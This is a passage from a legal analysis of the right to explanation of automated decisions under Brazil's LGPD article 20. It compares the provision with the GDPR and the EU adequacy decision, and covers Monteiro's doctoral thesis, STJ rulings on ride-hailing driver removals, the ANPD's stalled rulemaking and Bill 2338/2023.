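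Article 20 took effect only in September 2020, after the guarantee of a human reviewer had been deleted, so the guarantee was never in force. A Brazilian bank may still use a human reviewer, but article 20 does not require one. The deletion left in place the duty to provide information about criteria and procedures, which is the basis of the right to explanation. But it reversed the comparison for the mortgage applicant. The GDPR entitles the applicant to human intervention if a European bank relies on the contract exception, while the LGPD does not entitle a Brazilian applicant to it.

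The abstract of Monteiro's thesis reuses much of the wording of his 2018 abstract, but not its conclusion that Brazilian law went further than the GDPR. His main hypothesis there is that a right to explanation exists, but he considers it uncertain how to make it work in practice. The LGPD is still more coherent than the GDPR in one respect, because article 20 covers both review and information and applies them to the same decisions, while in Europe a court had to connect article 15, article 22 and a recital. But article 20 is not fully coherent either, because it provides for a review without specifying who or what must carry it out.

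### The EU's own assessment of Brazil

European institutions had to make a similar comparison when they considered whether companies could send personal data to Brazil without further authorisation. The EU allows such transfers if a country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to its own, though it need not be identical.

On 4 November 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, wrote in its *Opinion 28/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* that article 20 "in substance mirrors" article 22 of the GDPR. The opinion does not discuss article 20's lack of a prohibition or of a human reviewer, though both are substantive differences.

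The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179*, which approved the transfers on 26 January 2026, likewise describes the LGPD as treating automated decisions in a "similar" way. It quotes the current text of article 20 without commenting on who conducts the review. The Commission probably gave the matter little attention partly because it expected it to come up rarely. It notes that a controller dealing directly with people in the EU will typically make any automated decision about them, and that the GDPR applies to that controller anyway. The decision is therefore poor evidence that the two rights are equally wide, and it does not support the view that Brazil's is wider.

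The European Commission writes that commercial and industrial secrecy is not a "blanket ground for refusal" under the LGPD, and that controllers must find ways to disclose information while protecting their secrets. That would help the mortgage applicant considerably, but the reasoning is weak. The Commission relies partly on Brazil's Law on Access to Information, which is mainly about records held by public bodies. It also infers from the ANPD's power to audit that a controller cannot refuse a request on grounds of secrecy, but article 20 provides for the audit in cases where a controller has withheld information on those grounds.

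European law now limits claims of trade secrecy more firmly. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, a controller that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access if disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The LGPD gives applicants no comparable procedure.

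The EDPB was more cautious than the Commission and asked it to monitor how the secrecy exceptions affect people's rights to information and access in practice. The Commission's interpretation does not bind a Brazilian judge, but an applicant's lawyer or the ANPD can cite it. The Commission also points out that the ANPD's rules on penalties do not allow it to class a violation of a data subject's rights as a light infringement.

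## What became of the argument in scholarship, courts and regulation

Three years after the paper, Monteiro returned to the question in a 385-page doctoral thesis at the University of São Paulo. He still argued that the LGPD contains a right to explanation, but gave much more space to why the right is hard to use and what could be done about it. He finished the thesis while working on data protection at Twitter, and he thanks the company's team for letting him see how the subject works in practice.

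Monteiro also based the right on "informational due process", in addition to the articles of the statute. This is the idea that people facing an automated decision should have procedural guarantees like those of a party in court. American scholars developed it, and Brazilian scholars and constitutional judges have gradually adopted it. Monteiro concludes from it that controllers owe people an explanation even when a decision is only partly automated, although article 20 covers only fully automated decisions. Under this reading, a bank could no longer avoid explaining its rates by letting managers lower them by a quarter of a point.

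Informational due process has the disadvantage of being further from the law's text. A judge can apply article 20 as it stands, but before relying on informational due process would have to accept that it binds private companies. Monteiro admits that its outlines are unclear.

### Three groups of obstacles

Monteiro divides the obstacles into legal, cognitive and institutional ones. The legal obstacles are trade secrecy and the definition of personal data. He repeats his 2018 proposal to judge secrecy case by case and suggests two compromises. Neutral outsiders could audit a system, and controllers could produce public and restricted versions of their risk assessments.

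Monteiro objects that the definition of personal data can leave out statistics that don't describe any particular person, such as the payment habits in a postcode, even when companies use them to treat people differently. He would rather define personal data by how the processing affects people. He thinks the LGPD arguably already leans toward this approach, but he concedes at the end of the thesis that current laws may not be enough.

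On the cognitive obstacles, Monteiro draws on the American researcher Jenna Burrell, who distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company may keep its system secret, only people with technical training may understand it, or even its programmers may be unable to interpret how it works. Monteiro adds that technical knowledge is unevenly spread. He therefore wants controllers to write explanations for an average member of the affected group, and to do more to explain more opaque systems.

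That last rule is sensible, since otherwise a bank could reduce its duties by choosing a model that nobody understands. But a heavier duty doesn't make the model easier to interpret. Monteiro answers that some methods explain results by showing how they change with the data, without describing the model's internal steps. These methods also protect trade secrets.

The institutional obstacles concern the regulators and courts that would have to enforce the right. Monteiro had little Brazilian experience to study, because the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, had started work only in November 2020. He looked at European regulators instead, charted their shortage of in-house expertise, and compared their budgets with the revenues of the technology companies they supervise. He concluded that enforcement depends on a regulator's money, staff and independence.

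### Fitting the explanation to the case

Monteiro's proposed framework first classifies a system by risk and opacity. Risk can be low, moderate or high, depending on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and how easily someone could reverse it. Opacity also has three levels: anyone can follow the system, only people with the right training can, or it is a "black box" whose intermediate steps nobody can interpret.

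He applies the scales to three examples. Police facial recognition is high-risk and a black box. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms are high-risk with medium opacity, as are systems that look for fraud in welfare claims. Between 2013 and 2015, one such system in Michigan cut people off from unemployment benefits with no human supervision, and a state review found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong.

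All three examples are high-risk, so they don't show how the framework would treat lower-risk cases. Monteiro says the platforms might later deserve a higher rating, although "high" is already the top of his scale.

Under the framework, the controller must also consider the context, what the person receiving the explanation needs to know, how complex the system is and whether the person can challenge the result. Monteiro also lists five guarantees of informational due process: an unbiased process, information, comprehension, a chance to contest the decision, and review by someone other than whoever made it. He develops only information and comprehension in detail.

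Monteiro's thesis distinguishes information, which is access to the data behind a decision, from comprehension, which is understanding how the controller weighed the data and why it reached the result. He uses the STJ's 2014 credit-scoring rulings as an example of information, and adds that access to data does not necessarily let people understand a decision. In 2018 he had treated those rulings as recognising a right to explanation, but by the standard of his thesis they recognise only part of one.

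Monteiro's worked example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as likely reoffenders about twice as often as white ones. Monteiro first considers the context. The state is restricting people's liberty, he reasons, so the risk is very high and the state owes an explanation to the public as well as to the defendant.

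The public mainly needs safeguards before anyone uses the program, such as a published risk assessment, an audit for discrimination and a record of each step the program takes. The defendant mainly needs an explanation of the specific decision afterwards, good enough to judge whether to contest the score. The defendant also needs some account of the system in general, access to the data and a way to request an audit.

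Monteiro's argument about complexity is weak because he describes the neural networks used in facial recognition but never examines how COMPAS works. COMPAS is a statistical score based largely on criminal records and answers to a questionnaire, and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps the formula secret. A court could therefore learn a lot by ordering the owner to disclose the formula, whereas it would learn very little from the disclosure of a neural network.

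The 2018 paper left open what kind of explanation the mortgage applicant should get. Under the framework, the person directly affected should get mainly the reasons for their own result, so the bank should send the decision-level letter. But Monteiro presents the framework as guidance, and no bank has to follow it unless a court or the ANPD adopts something similar.

Scholars have not settled the matter. Monteiro's thesis partly answers the complaint by Lopes and colleagues that nobody knows what the right contains. It gives data controllers a list of questions to work through, but two careful controllers could still use it and give quite different explanations.

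### What the courts have required

One of the court cases in the thesis shows that a judge can obtain an explanation without relying on article 20. In a labour lawsuit against the ride-hailing company 99, the judge ordered an audit of the app to help decide whether a driver was an employee. The audit was to find out how the app distributed rides, how it set drivers' pay, and whether a driver's ratings or acceptance of earlier rides affected access to new ones. This system-level explanation was meant to serve as evidence in the lawsuit.

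*A visão dos tribunais sobre a revisão das decisões automatizadas* (Silva and Silva, 2023) examined how courts approach the right to review in Article 20. The STJ considered the subject on 18 June 2024 in Special Appeal (REsp) 2.135.783, a driver's challenge to his permanent removal from a ride-hailing platform. Justice Nancy Andrighi was the rapporteur.

The court ruled against the driver, but it held that the information behind his removal was personal data, so the LGPD applied. The platform had to tell him why it had suspended his profile, and he could ask for a review and defend himself. But if the alleged conduct is serious enough, a platform may suspend a driver at once and hear the defence later. It may make the removal permanent if it considers the driver's answer and still concludes that he broke its rules.

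The ruling supports Monteiro's argument because it requires a reason for a particular decision. Súmula 550, the STJ's earlier statement on credit scores, requires disclosure only of the data and their sources. However, the reason in a case like this is an accusation, and a driver who learns that the platform suspects fraud on a certain trip can answer it without knowing how the software flagged the trip.

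The mortgage applicant has not broken any rule. The bank's equivalent reason would be that the applicant seems likely to default, which a high interest rate already roughly implies. To give the applicant as much useful information as the driver had, the bank would have to name the phone bill and the postcode. A court could require this only by extending the ruling.

Lower courts have since used the ruling in favour of platforms. One appeals panel cited it when upholding a driver's removal, noting that the platform had told the driver of the violation and reconsidered the case through its internal procedure. In another case, an appeal court reversed a judgment that had favoured a driver. It found that the platform had warned him about his cancellation rate and offered a review after removing him. It also accepted the platform's own screen records as valid evidence.

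In both cases, it mattered a great deal that the driver had received notice and a chance to respond. This protects drivers, but a platform can provide it while revealing very little about its system. The use of screen records makes this more of a problem. A driver who disputes a cancellation rate may need to know which cancellations the system counted, and whether it counted those that were the passenger's fault.

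These cases also show that a review can achieve little when the platform reconsiders its own decision. Monteiro's fifth guarantee calls for a different reviewer, preferably a person, with the power to change the result. He writes that the current article 20 does not provide one.

### The ANPD's unfinished rules

The ANPD could fill many of these gaps by explaining what "criteria and procedures" means in practice. It has two projects that directly concern article 20, but neither has produced a rule. *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026*, the agency's progress report (Machado and Vieira, 2026), describes where both stood on 30 June 2026.

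The first project is a regulation on data subjects' rights. ANPD staff circulated a draft internally in May and June 2025, and the agency later published an analysis of the draft's likely impact. A year after the internal consultation, the board had still not decided whether to open the draft to public comment, and the director responsible for it had asked for more technical analysis.

The second project, on artificial intelligence, began in May 2024 and is meant to include guidance on interpreting article 20. The ANPD invited outside contributions that November and has since summarised them, but its staff were still writing the draft. The agenda describes article 20 as about the right to review automated decisions and does not mention explanation. This may just be shorthand, but if the guidance has the same emphasis, it could set out a procedure for reviews and leave the duty to inform as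 vague as it is now.

By October, the agency had completed or closed only two of the 19 items on its 2025–2026 agenda, according to Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*. Sixteen were under way, including both of these projects, and one had not begun. In an earlier count, the ANPD identified the item not yet begun as its guidance on using personal data to protect credit, which could matter to the mortgage applicant. (The agenda did not require work on it to start until the second half of 2026.)

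Monteiro's worry about resources explains only part of the delay. Queiroz reports that the ANPD grew from 50 staff in 2021 to 412 in October 2026, although most are on temporary contracts or on loan from other public bodies. The agency has also worked faster on a new law protecting children online, which the government made it responsible for in September 2025. According to Machado and Vieira, it first invited comments on the scope of that law in late November and had a draft guide ready by the end of April. The AI project still had no finished draft 19 months after its call for contributions.

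The ANPD's original agenda gave priority to projects carried over from the previous agenda, including both projects on article 20. The agency still had good reason to move quickly, because the new law came with urgent duties.

Enforcement has not filled the gap either. Queiroz counts 36 proceedings since November 2020 that could lead to penalties, of which the ANPD had concluded eight. Twenty-one began because organisations did not respond when the agency checked whether they had a data protection officer and a channel for people's requests. The larger cases he describes involve children's data, leaks and the sharing of customer data, and none is about a refusal to explain an automated decision.

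The work will probably continue into the next agenda. On 1 September 2026 the ANPD (2026) asked for suggestions for 2027–2028 and named AI and data subjects' rights among the themes. Lobato (2026) reports in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* that the agency is also setting up an in-house AI centre to better analyse complex systems, including automated decisions. The centre addresses the lack of expertise that Monteiro worried about and could make the agency's audits more useful, if it decides to carry them out.

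### The artificial intelligence bill

Congress could settle part of the dispute by passing Bill 2338/2023, which contains an express right to explanation. The explanation would have to cover how the criteria applied to the person's situation and, where appropriate, how they were weighted. A bank that counted a mortgage applicant's postcode against them would then have to tell them so and, unless it could show that disclosing the weighting was not "appropriate", say how much the postcode counted.

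The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies since the Senate approved it in December 2024. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off a vote until the two houses could agree on a text (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The deputy in charge of the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). He still had that role in late August, during the election campaign (PB Agora, 2026, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*). The wording on explanation could therefore still change.

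The right to human review might return through a separate bill. On 23 June 2026 TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reported that the science and technology committee had approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers. The bill includes transparency duties and a right to human review of automated decisions. Committee approval is an early step, and even a provision that Congress passes may not become law, as President Bolsonaro's 2019 veto showed.

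Critics of Monteiro can ask why Congress would create a right that Brazilians already have. One answer is that legislators often write down a disputed right to end the dispute. In a close parallel, the EU included an express right to explanation in its 2024 AI Act, and in 2025 the CJEU still found such a right in the older GDPR. Likewise, while the Brazilian bill was before the Senate, the STJ held that the LGPD required a platform to give its reasons.

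The artificial intelligence bill is weak evidence that the LGPD contains no right to explanation, even if its added detail suggests that the existing right is narrower than the one it proposes. If the bill fails, a bank's lawyer may argue that Congress considered the fuller right and rejected it. That argument would not be very strong, since a long bill can fail for many reasons unrelated to explanations.
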